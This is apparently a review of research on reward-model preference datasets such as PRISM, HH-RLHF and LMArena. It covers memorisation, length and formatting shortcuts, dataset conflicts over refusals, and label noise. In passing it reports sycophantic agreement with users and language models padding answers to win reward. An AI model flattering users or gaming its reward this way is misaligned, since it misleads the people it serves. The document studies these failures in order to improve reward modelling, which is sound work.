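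memorisation = average P(chosen over rejected) with the pair in the training data − average P(chosen over rejected) without it

Suppose reward models give the chosen answer an average probability of 0.95 when trained on the pair and 0.60 when trained without it. The memorisation score is the difference, 0.35. If the second probability were 0.94, the score would be only 0.01, because the models could predict this preference almost as well from what they learned from other pairs.

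To estimate both averages, the researchers trained a reward model on each of 25 random subsets of a dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They kept or removed all of a person's pairs together, so that a model could not learn someone's tastes from one conversation and apply them to another. The base model had only 1 billion parameters, but a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model produced strongly correlated scores.

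They did this for PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people, and for an English-language part of Community Alignment, with 137,000 pairs from 770 people. Both datasets include detailed records about the participants. Language models then annotated every answer for 84 features, including length, politeness, emotion and refusal. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict each pair's memorisation score from these features and the records, and calculated how much each feature contributed. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment.

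#### Which model wrote the answer

In PRISM, the most important feature was which language models wrote the two answers. The reward models were not given these models' names but could recognise their styles. The reward models consistently scored some models' answers higher, and people tended to prefer those models too. When a person chose the answer from a less popular model, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had memorised it.

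This shortcut works within PRISM because some language models write better answers than others. It helps much less when a developer uses the reward model for best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, because both compare answers from a single language model and there is no difference in authorship to detect. On PRISM, the reward models' predictions were markedly worse for pairs of answers from the same language model, even when those pairs were in their training data, which hints at how they would perform in these uses.

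The same shortcut could exist in UltraFeedback, which also mixes answers from different models. HH-RLHF should be less prone to it because it pairs answers from one family of models. Verhoeven and colleagues did not test either dataset.

#### Who judged the answers

One language model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, so the reward models could not tell answers apart by their author. In this dataset, information about the participants had the second-largest influence on memorisation. The reward models did badly on unseen pairs from people with no education beyond secondary school, and could fit these people's preferences only by memorising them. These participants did not differ from the others in their command of English or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's makers had organised to include more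 people with less education.

Verhoeven and colleagues treat the recruitment wave as an artifact of how the dataset was collected. But less educated participants may have wanted something different from a chatbot, and the dataset may have contained too few of them for the reward models to learn what they wanted. In that case, the reward models failed to learn a real preference. Education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely in these data, so the study cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

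#### Length and its exceptions

Length, by contrast, influenced the reward models' predictions more for unseen pairs than for pairs they had trained on. On unseen pairs, they tended to favour the longer or more complex answer. They didn't need to memorise pairs in which the person had also chosen that answer. If the person had chosen the shorter one, the models usually got the pair right only after seeing it in training. In PRISM, the chosen answer in some of the most heavily memorised pairs was a single word.

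Similarly, the reward models easily learned to favour answers that complied with a request, but had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a refusal.

Training accuracy is misleading when a reward model has memorised the training pairs in which the shorter answer won. The model can rank these pairs correctly, along with those in which the longer answer won, and so appear to have learned when brevity is better. Memorisation doesn't help with new answers, and the model again favours longer ones.

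#### Strong preferences

The more strongly people preferred one answer in a pair, the better the reward models predicted that preference after training on the pair. For unseen pairs, predictions hardly improved as preferences got stronger. The researchers had expected the opposite pattern, in which a good reward model would use general rules for clear-cut pairs and memorise only the close calls.

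In PRISM, the training method may partly explain why strength of preference predicts memorisation. Participants scored each answer, and the researchers built the difference between the scores into the loss, which directly affects how the models treat pairs with large differences. But in Community Alignment, the reward models had no such information, and strength of preference was still among the main predictors of memorisation.

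#### Limits of the memorisation study

All these findings are associations, as Verhoeven and colleagues stress. To show that recognising an author's style causes the memorisation, researchers would have to change the reward model's internal representation of style and see whether the memorisation changes. The figure for unseen pairs is also noisy, because it averages only five models for each pair. Most robustness papers rely on datasets other than PRISM and Community Alignment. The study shows that traces of the collection process can affect what reward models learn, but not how much they do so in HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or Skywork-80K.

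### Before and after HH-RLHF

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) offers a rare comparison of a reward model trained with and without HH-RLHF. It used two versions of a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one trained on three other datasets and one trained on those three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were the intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers called the other 17 "spoiler" features because a model might learn to reward them by accident. These included eloquence and a positive tone. The researchers used regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the reward score with the others held constant.

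The earlier version scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, while the version also trained on HH-RLHF scored them 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. Training on HH-RLHF therefore gave the model a preference that the dataset's makers intended and weakened a superficial one, although eloquence still earned a sizeable bonus. A heavily reused dataset can evidently reduce a model's reliance on surface features as well as increase it.

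The later model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of HH-RLHF pairs, even though it had trained on them. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier model agreed with the human label and the later one did not. Revel and colleagues attribute some of these disagreements to ambiguous pairs and noise in the dataset, so not all of them are the reward model's mistakes.

### When length and structure make an answer better

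Length can correlate with preference without being an artifact. A longer explanation may contain a step that a shorter one leaves out, and a numbered list can make instructions easier to follow. In such cases the feature predicts the label because it helps the reader or accompanies something that does, and a reward model that ignored it would be worse. The structured answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* are the best example, since human judges favored them about as much as the reward models did.

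This is also a problem for the definition in *RRM*, which treats every preference that does not depend on the prompt as an artifact. Some of these preferences are legitimate, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that an answer should be safe whatever the prompt. If two answers are irrelevant to the prompt and one is dangerous, their method labels the pair a tie, although most people would want the reward model to prefer the safe one. Testing a model with mismatched prompts therefore measures how much it relies on the answers alone, which is an upper limit on how much it relies on artifacts of this kind.

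Liu and colleagues propose a narrower criterion in *DynaCF*. A longer or better formatted chosen answer does no harm if the reward model would still prefer it without the extra length or formatting. It is a problem if removing them weakens or reverses the preference while the content stays the same. By this standard, a pair can mislead one reward model and not another, so nobody can identify the harmful pairs from the dataset alone.

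An experiment in the same paper supports this. It tested a method that gives less weight to pairs on which the reward model reacts strongly to superficial changes. Accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 69.0% to 66.4% when the researchers measured these reactions once, before training, but rose to 73.1% when they kept measuring them during training. They argue that a model has not formed its shortcuts before training, so early measurements single out the wrong pairs.

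The criterion works well for bold type, which can be removed without changing the content, but it is harder to apply to length. Deleting a repeated sentence and deleting a useful example both shorten an answer, but only the first leaves its content intact. The same difficulty affects how to interpret the human judgments in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where people mostly disliked answers that GPT-4o had lengthened under an instruction to change nothing else. This result does not show that people dislike long answers in general, because long answers often contain more content.

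If longer answers tend to be better in the training data, a reward model can learn that correlation accurately and still overrate padded answers. This matters during optimisation, because a language model rewarded for longer answers can add words without adding information, and length then no longer predicts quality.

The mix of prompts matters too. Mathematics makes up half of the Magpie pairs in Skywork-80K, and numbered steps are often helpful in a solution. If a reward model trained on these pairs also favours numbered steps in a letter of condolence, it has applied a preference that suits most of its training data but not the letter.

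## Which preferences and failures can each dataset show?

A dataset can show whether a reward model overvalues numbered lists only if it contains pairs in which just one answer has a list. Movva and colleagues use "measurable preferences" for the ways a dataset's paired answers differ, and "expressed preferences" for the differences that also predict which answer is labeled as preferred.

A dataset of travel advice, for example, can measure a preference about luxury hotels if many of its pairs compare an answer that recommends them with one that doesn't. If the luxury answers win half of those pairs, the annotators were indifferent or evenly split, and the dataset shows no overall preference. If no answer mentions luxury, the pairs cannot show what the annotators would have chosen, or whether a reward model trained on them is biased towards luxury hotels.

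### From pairs of answers to named features

Movva and colleagues wanted to find both kinds of preference without starting from a list of suspects. Their method has four steps.

An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its content. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's captures how the two answers differ, but in a form nobody can read.

They then train a separate sparse autoencoder on each dataset's differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a short list of features, most of which must be zero for any given input. Each autoencoder here has 32 features, with an average of four active for each pair. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of it and negative when answer B does.

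Next, a language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes in a phrase how the two answers differ, such as "uses emojis". A second language model checks the description on 300 other pairs by judging which answer fits it better. The researchers drop the feature if these judgments do not correlate significantly with its values. No step so far uses the labels, so the makers of a dataset could learn what it can measure before paying annotators.

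The last step brings in the labels. For each feature, the researchers fit

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β × z + γ × L)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), z is the value of the feature and L is the difference in word count between the answers. Since L has its own term, β captures what the feature adds once length is accounted for. The researchers report each effect as a change in win rate, meaning how much more often answer A should win when it has more of the feature than when answer B does. They shuffled the order of the answers, so an effect of −30 percentage points means that the answer with the feature wins about 35% of the time and the other about 65%.

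### How much the features explain

The researchers compared the features' predictions with those of a reward model they fine-tuned on each dataset. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a predictor rates "A wins" as more likely for a random pair that A won than for a random pair that A lost. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward models 0.766.

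Results for individual datasets vary widely around the averages. On LMArena votes, the features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but on HH-RLHF only 30%. The named features therefore give a fairly complete account of what a reward model can learn from LMArena, but they miss most of the predictable signal in HH-RLHF, on which much robustness research relies.

Some evidence suggests that the features reflect people's reasons. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained why they preferred an answer, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random. Movva and colleagues point out that the features are correlational, but a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal.

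A simple classifier averaged an AUC of 0.704 when the embedding model was given both the prompt and the answer, and 0.703 when it was given only the answer. Movva and colleagues suggest that answers often reveal the prompt, as when one begins by mentioning a trip to Rome for under $1,000. The result is consistent with the concern behind *RRM* that comparing the answers alone is enough to predict many labels.

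Prompts may still affect the labels, since a general-purpose embedding may capture what a text is about without capturing whether an answer suits its prompt. The fine-tuned reward model, which processes the prompt and answer together, reached 0.789 on HH-RLHF against 0.645 for the classifier, and some of that gap may come from better use of the prompt. The researchers had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, where the prompt probably matters most.

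### The same instruction with different answers

The features show how much the answers in PRISM and Community Alignment differ, even though the annotators received the same instruction. In PRISM, the feature with the largest effect is saying something informative instead of refusing or giving a brief acknowledgement, which raises an answer's win rate by 44 points. Other features concern whether an answer takes a position on abortion, religion or politics. Community Alignment's features mostly concern what an answer recommends, such as budget or luxury options, practical steps or a change of mindset. PRISM can therefore reveal a reward model's bias for or against evasive answers, while Community Alignment is better suited to revealing a bias towards particular advice.

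*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Community Alignment, directly tested whether such gaps limit learning. It focused on two dimensions from the World Values Survey: secular and rational versus traditional values, and self-expression versus survival, meaning economic and physical security. In one example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the language model hardly ever writes the religious answer, annotators will rarely be able to choose it.

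When 21 language models each wrote sets of four answers to everyday prompts, only 15% of the sets on average contained an answer that expressed traditional values, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single response raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared three sets of answers to PRISM's prompts. One Llama model wrote the first set, sampling each answer independently. The second was PRISM's original set from 21 models. For the third, the Llama model wrote several deliberately diverse answers together. GPT-4o labelled every set according to one chosen value, for instance by always preferring the more traditional answer. The researchers then trained language models on the labelled sets, and GPT-4o judged whether the trained models expressed the value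 more than the original models did. Models trained on either set of independently sampled answers won about half of the comparisons, no better than chance. Those trained on the diverse answers won roughly 70% to 90%.

The labelling rule was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the answers. GPT-4o's judgments agreed with hand labels only 78% to 86% of the time, but this affected all three sets. The experiment trained language models directly, without a separate reward model. A reward model would have the same problem, because it cannot learn how to score a traditional answer from pairs that don't contain one.

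Diverse answers can also mislead a reward model. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one example, a user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the answer recommends renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. Annotators probably rejected it because it was beside the point. A reward model could instead learn to penalise sustainability itself and give a low score to a good answer about recycling.

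### Datasets that disagree

The table lists some of the features Movva and colleagues found. Length is held constant, and the last column gives the share of pairs in which each feature was active.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
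| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| SHP (Reddit) | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |

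The datasets conflict most clearly on safety. HH-RLHF annotators tended to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests, while LMArena voters tended to reject refusals. In the strongest examples of LMArena's refusal feature, a model appropriately refused a toxic request, and the winning answer was often unsafe.

Since the features in the table come from separate autoencoders, Movva and colleagues also had a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena voters liked an informal tone, whereas the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of it. A critical stance that stressed negative consequences helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment.

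None of these groups need be wrong. A joke that amuses readers of a Reddit thread may be unwelcome from an assistant. But the differences become a problem when datasets are combined, as in Unified-Feedback, which contains both HH-RLHF and LMArena votes. The figures in the table imply that a refusal wins about 57% of the relevant pairs in HH-RLHF and 35% in LMArena. If a mixture had equal numbers of both, refusals would win 46%, and a reward model that could not tell the sources apart would be nearly indifferent to them. In other proportions, the win rate would be closer to that of the larger source. A reward model may also recognise each source by the style of its conversations and learn both preferences. How it scores refusals would then depend on which dataset a new prompt resembles.

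A failure can also be easier to see in some datasets than in others. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in three datasets by having a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in LMArena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

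Part of this variation arises because the two answers differ in agreeableness more often in some datasets than in others. They were equally agreeable in 40% of HH-RLHF pairs, 52% of LMArena pairs and 70% of Community Alignment pairs. Among the pairs that differed, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and LMArena, and 52% in Community Alignment. HH-RLHF annotators therefore favoured agreement no more than LMArena voters did, but they had a more agreeable answer to choose in a larger share of pairs.

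Agreement is often appropriate, so cases where the user is wrong are more informative. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was +23.4 points in LMArena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. An audit would find a serious problem in LMArena but none in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute some of this difference to the annotators' roles. LMArena voters may pick the answer they like, whereas Community Alignment's annotators worked in a setting that drew attention to values. The study examined labels without training models on them, so it does not show how much of this preference a reward model would learn.

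### Relabelling LMArena

Movva and colleagues did run that further test for refusals. They trained a small reward model on LMArena votes, and it scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where random guessing would score 25%. They then took the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained the model again. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while its accuracy on the rest of the benchmark stayed within the original model's margin of error.

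A score so far below chance means that the reward model had learned to prefer compliance over refusal and did so consistently. Changing 1,000 labels reversed much of this preference, although the data came from two LMArena releases that contain about 240,000 comparisons before filtering.

The size of the gain also depends on the test. RewardBench 2 favours refusing harmful requests. PPE Preference consists of LMArena votes, so it may well favour the model from before the relabelling. The votes are also used to rate language models on a leaderboard. When the researchers recalculated those ratings with the 1,000 labels swapped, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A model with a 50-point lead over another should win 57% of the time.

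### One question with four right answers

Most reward model tests assume that one answer to a prompt is better for everyone. A reward model that always favors one style can do well on them, and they cannot show whether it would adjust when a user needs something else. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests for this failure with answers created to suit different user needs.

The dataset began with 3,371 prompts from existing benchmarks. Each prompt got four style profiles, which varied along five dimensions: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each dimension has five levels, and any two profiles had to be at least eight levels apart in total. A pool of seven language models wrote the answers. In a separate call, a model from the pool compared the four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that answer would be best. After filtering,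 1,097 sets remained.

One set concerns the definition of armed robbery. A terse, highly formal answer suits a prompt from someone preparing legal documents, while a casual, wordy one suits a prompt about explaining the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop. Both answers are acceptable in general, but each is right for only one of these prompts.

A reward model that ignored the prompt would pick the right answer out of four 25% of the time. Zhou and Li tested 24 models and scoring methods. The best score was 49.27%, from Qwen3-235B, a general language model that they prompted to rank the answers. The best trained reward model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, reached 49.16%.

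The test also included two paraphrases of each prompt. The Skywork model ranked the four answers identically under all three wordings 58% of the time, while Qwen3-235B did so only 16% of the time. High consistency by itself doesn't show that a reward model is good, since one that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

The newer Skywork model beat its predecessor by about 37 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs, which test resistance to an attractive style. The gain was much smaller on *RMGAP*'s pairwise comparisons, where the new series' 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.0% and the earlier one 64.7%. Resisting an attractive style and choosing the style a user needs seem to be largely separate skills, and the newer training data improved mainly the first.

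The scores are harder to interpret as a measure of failure in real use. Language models wrote the answers and the final prompts and did most of the quality checks, while Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the sets by hand. Some prompts may suit two of the answers almost equally well, in which case even a careful person would sometimes miss the intended one. The test is also only in English, and it leaves out refusals, so it provides no evidence about the conflict between HH-RLHF and LMArena.

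### Do datasets decide which failures researchers study?

Some of the evidence suggests that the available datasets determine which failures researchers look for. Four of the eight robustness papers compared earlier address length, format or other aspects of style, which vary in almost any collection of answers from language models. None addresses the failure in *RMGAP*, which Zhou and Li could test only by generating new answers and prompts.

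Datasets can also influence researchers' view of what people want. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, asked GPT-4o to name the reasons behind 18,319 LMArena votes. Twenty-one categories covered more than 89% of the distinct preferences it named. Clarity appeared in 48% of the votes, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. The researchers attribute this emphasis partly to LMArena, which pairs strong models with weak ones and receives many technical questions. If someone used the list to decide which failures matter, their choices would reflect that mix of models and questions.

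But researchers also study length and format because they are easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters to measure length and line breaks to measure the number of paragraphs. Deciding whether an answer suits a grieving user, by contrast, takes a person or a capable language model. The paper also justifies its choice of five style biases by precedent, since earlier work or its own experiments had shown that models exploit them. Precedent can keep researchers studying a bias long after the dataset that first drew attention to it has gone out of use.

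User complaints may also explain the interest in some failures. They are a good explanation for the interest in sycophancy, which led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in April 2025, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note. They are a weaker explanation for the interest in length. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that conciseness explained 15% of votes, far fewer than thoroughness, although people who vote on a website may not be the ones who complain about long answers.

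Researchers may also study length and format because they are common problems. Movva and colleagues did not set up their method to look for formatting, but it still showed that people preferred structured answers in several datasets with different annotators. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a similar open-ended search for features that predict the labels in RewardBench 2. In the benchmark's section on staying on topic, nine of the ten strongest features concerned length, layout and similar properties rather than particular words. In the safety section, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly wherever they appeared. These results make it unlikely that researchers study length and format purely out of habit. They do not rule out an influence from the data, because language models wrote most of the answers in both cases and tend to format them similarly.

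Open-ended searches for biases face the same limit as the datasets they search. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find a reward model's biases from 50 sampled pairs, without a list of suspected biases. A language model proposes explanations for the reward model's choices. The researchers keep those that hold up when they edit the answers accordingly and that come from pairs on which people disagreed with the reward model. The method can only find a bias that affects at least one of the 50 pairs, so it would miss a bias about religious consolation if no answer in those pairs offered any.

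The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that a dataset limits which failures anyone can find with it, and the experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that the limit can be severe. The claim that this limit also explains what researchers choose to study rests mostly on inference. Someone could test it by comparing the failures investigated by research groups that use different datasets, or by checking whether interest in a failure rises after the release of a dataset that can measure it. It would also help to know which biases researchers looked for and failed to find, but they seldom publish such results.

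A more direct experiment would train the same base model identically on several datasets, then run the same broad search for failures on each resulting reward model. Such comparisons are rare. Djuhera and colleagues found that earlier comparisons of datasets for training language models directly on preferences covered only small subsets and used different models and training settings. The evidence on which preferences each dataset can measure is also incomplete, because the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed do not include UltraFeedback or Skywork-80K.

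## How many of the labels are wrong?

In one test pair from HH-RLHF, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether it is safe to drive. One answer suggests trying to drive as a test. The other recommends not driving drunk and offers to call an Uber. The human label marks the first answer as better, and few people would agree with it. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports this pair from an audit of the dataset.

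Strictly, label noise means mistakes like this one, which a careful judge would reverse, but researchers often use the term more loosely to include disagreement and inconsistency. If one annotator prefers a brief answer and another prefers a detailed one, they disagree but neither is wrong. A single annotator may also judge the same pair differently on two days, perhaps because the answers are about equally good. All three make labels harder to predict, and researchers can't tell them apart in a dataset with one label per pair.

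### Disagreement between people

Measuring disagreement takes several labels for the same pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, four annotators compared the two answers directly and marked their preference as slight or significant. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed the individual labels in both datasets. They found that annotators preferred different answers, and at least one had more than a slight preference, on 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref.

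They also report a weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between two annotators' labels, so labels two steps apart on the scale count four times as much as labels one step apart. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref, so disagreement was only 39% and 27% below the chance level. The public HelpSteer2 data contains less disagreement because the dataset's makers left out the samples where it was high.

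To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Length contributed to disagreement in 44% of HelpSteer2's diverging pairs and 38% of MultiPref's. Formatting and ambiguous requests were also common causes. In one ambiguous request, a user told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the database's virtues, and the other displayed its command prompt.

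Errors in the answers contributed to the disagreement in 24% of diverging pairs in HelpSteer2 and 14% in MultiPref. Multiplying these figures by the share of pairs that diverge gives 5–6% of all pairs in each dataset, so most of the disagreement seems to reflect taste or interpretation. The estimate leaves out cases where annotators made the same mistake. One HelpSteer2 answer got the top helpfulness score for a reading list that included four references Song and colleagues could not verify.

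Disagreement between people limits test accuracy even when no label is wrong. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, and the test records the choice of one randomly selected person. A reward model that favours A has learned the majority's preference, but it will match the label only 60% of the time.

Reward models are also too confident about pairs without a clear winner. Zhang and colleagues tested a Skywork model on MultiPref and measured the win probability it gave to the answer it scored higher. This averaged 0.84 when annotators agreed on a winner, and still 0.76 when most of them called the pair a tie.

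### Inconsistency within one person

One participant in PRISM scored the same model reply to "Hello" three times. The reply was "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and the scores were 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM for similar items that the same person had scored more than once. In 136 of 683 comparisons (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of the 136 involved the same answer, and people may have good reasons to score different answers differently. In 44 cases the prompt, the answer and the model that wrote it were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. Because the researchers examined only cases with a large difference, these 44 do not show how often people are inconsistent.

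A robustness check in the same paper gives a much higher figure, 55% of 43,933 comparisons. The larger pool probably includes scores that one person gave to different answers to the same prompt, and a preference dataset is supposed to record those differences.

In the paper's other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests and considered three of the pairs equivalent in meaning. For these three, a person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. The average ratings of those two versions were 80 and 65, so some people may not have considered them equivalent.

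Inconsistent ratings don't always cancel out. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. But the researchers measured inconsistency here by how much a person's ratings varied across different requests on the same theme. Some of that variation may be sound judgment, because the requests were not equally harmful.

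These figures do not translate directly into wrong preference labels, because a person who scores every answer 20 points lower on a bad day is inconsistent but still prefers the same answers.

#### Choice blindness

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF test set. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness."

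Participants pointed out the swap in only 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never did. One had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The experiment does not show that 91% of preferences are arbitrary, because the page showed one answer without the other and participants had to remember what they had read. Some also noticed something odd without objecting, since 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps. The experiment is better evidence against the common safeguard of asking people to explain their choices in writing. If people readily justify a choice they did not make, a plausible explanation does little to confirm a label.

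The same participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels in only 56.1% of comparisons. When Anthropic created the dataset, its researchers agreed with the crowdworkers 63% of the time, as Wu notes. How many wrong labels this implies depends on whom one trusts. If the researchers were always right, 37% of the crowdworkers' labels were wrong. If instead both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate e, they would agree with probability

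(1 − e)² + e²

and 63% agreement would mean an error rate of about 25%. If they simply had different tastes, the labels might contain no mistakes at all.

### Estimating noise with a classifier

A cheaper method needs no new human labels. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for labels a classifier confidently contradicts. Cleanlab flagged 1.44% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% in the first version of HelpSteer, 6.09% in UltraFeedback, 38.97% in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP.

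HH-RLHF's estimated noise rate is more than ten times HelpSteer's, but these estimates probably depend heavily on the form of the labels. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback rate each answer separately, so a classifier can try to predict whether an answer's rating is high or low. HH-RLHF records only which of two answers won. The analysis covered 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so it apparently treated every chosen answer as good and every rejected answer as bad. A good answer that lost to a better one would then look like a labelling mistake.

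The low figure for UltraFeedback is doubtful too. When Djuhera and colleagues scored its pairs with the reward model FsfairX, the chosen answer scored higher in only 70% to 80% of them. Wu also mentions, without citing a source, that fixing a scoring bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of UltraFeedback's examples. If so, far more than 6% of the labels in a copy from before the fix would be wrong.

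### An audit of the HH-RLHF test set

Song and colleagues used language models to search for mistakes in the 8,552 test pairs of HH-RLHF. They first asked a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model which answer in a pair was better, and recorded the probability it gave to the human choice. They then asked 15 more times, each time including a different labeled pair with a similar prompt as an example.

They flagged 450 pairs, about 5% of the test set, because the examples changed this probability by an unusual amount compared with neighbouring pairs. A sharp fall suggests the label conflicts with the labels of similar pairs. A sharp rise usually means the model gave the human choice a very low probability without the examples.

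Next, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each flagged pair alongside the similar pair that had lowered the probability most. Its instructions were to report a contradiction only if at least one of the two labels was objectively wrong, and to let close calls stand. It identified 191 wrong labels, about 50 of them in the similar pairs. The remaining labels, roughly 141, were in flagged pairs and made up 31.5% of the 448 flagged pairs for which Gemini gave a valid verdict.

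The paper compares this 31.5% with 18.4% for pairs drawn at random from the test set. Both figures are the share of examined pairs whose label Gemini judged wrong, whether or not it also judged the comparison pair's label wrong. The flagging method works, since it finds suspect labels about 1.7 times as often as random selection does.

The 31.5% describes pairs chosen for looking suspicious, so it is not the error rate of the whole test set. The 18.4% is closer, but it comes from one model, which judged each pair alongside the neighbour that most contradicted it. Dividing the 191 errors by all 8,552 pairs gives 2.2%, which is almost certainly too low because Gemini checked only a small part of the test set.

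#### How far the judges agreed

Two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, judged the same pairs as Gemini. At least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38. Gemini had missed about 20 of the 118, which both of the other models found.

Any two models agreed on whether there was a contradiction in 60% to 68% of the pairs. That is only slightly better than the 53% to 57% expected by chance, given that Gemini reported a contradiction in 38% of pairs, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%.

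Song and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how strict each model was before calling a label wrong, but the models must also have differed over which labels were the worst. If Claude had simply applied Gemini's standard with a higher threshold, Gemini would have contradicted every label that Claude did, and the two would have agreed on about 87% of pairs.

No people judged the pairs again. As further evidence, the researchers had three language models, two of them from the Qwen family, pick the better answer in each test pair. The models picked the answer that the human had not chosen in about 37% of all pairs and in 73% to 83% of the 191 pairs that Gemini had classed as mislabeled. But they also did so in 53% to 61% of the flagged pairs that Gemini had classed as correctly labeled. This is probably partly circular, because the method flags pairs in which a Qwen model gives the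 human choice a low probability. The researchers caution that language models may agree with each other because they share biases.

### Why there is no single noise rate

The table collects the main estimates. The percentages give the share of labels that each judge disputed, while a higher kappa means more agreement.

| Method | Dataset | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among annotators | HelpSteer2 | κ = 0.389 | Zhang and colleagues |
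| Agreement among annotators | MultiPref | κ = 0.268 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Classifier with Cleanlab | HelpSteer | 3.58% | Pan and colleagues |
| Classifier with Cleanlab | UltraFeedback | 6.09% | Pan and colleagues |
| Reward model FsfairX | UltraFeedback | 20–30% | Djuhera and colleagues |
| Classifier with Cleanlab | HH-RLHF | 38.97% | Pan and colleagues |
| Anthropic's researchers | HH-RLHF | 37% | Wu |
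| New crowdworkers | HH-RLHF test | 43.9% | Wu |
| Three language models choosing an answer | HH-RLHF test | 35–39% | Song and colleagues |
| Gemini judging random pairs | HH-RLHF test | 18.4% | Song and colleagues |
| Gemini judging random pairs | HH-RLHF training | 14.9% | Song and colleagues |

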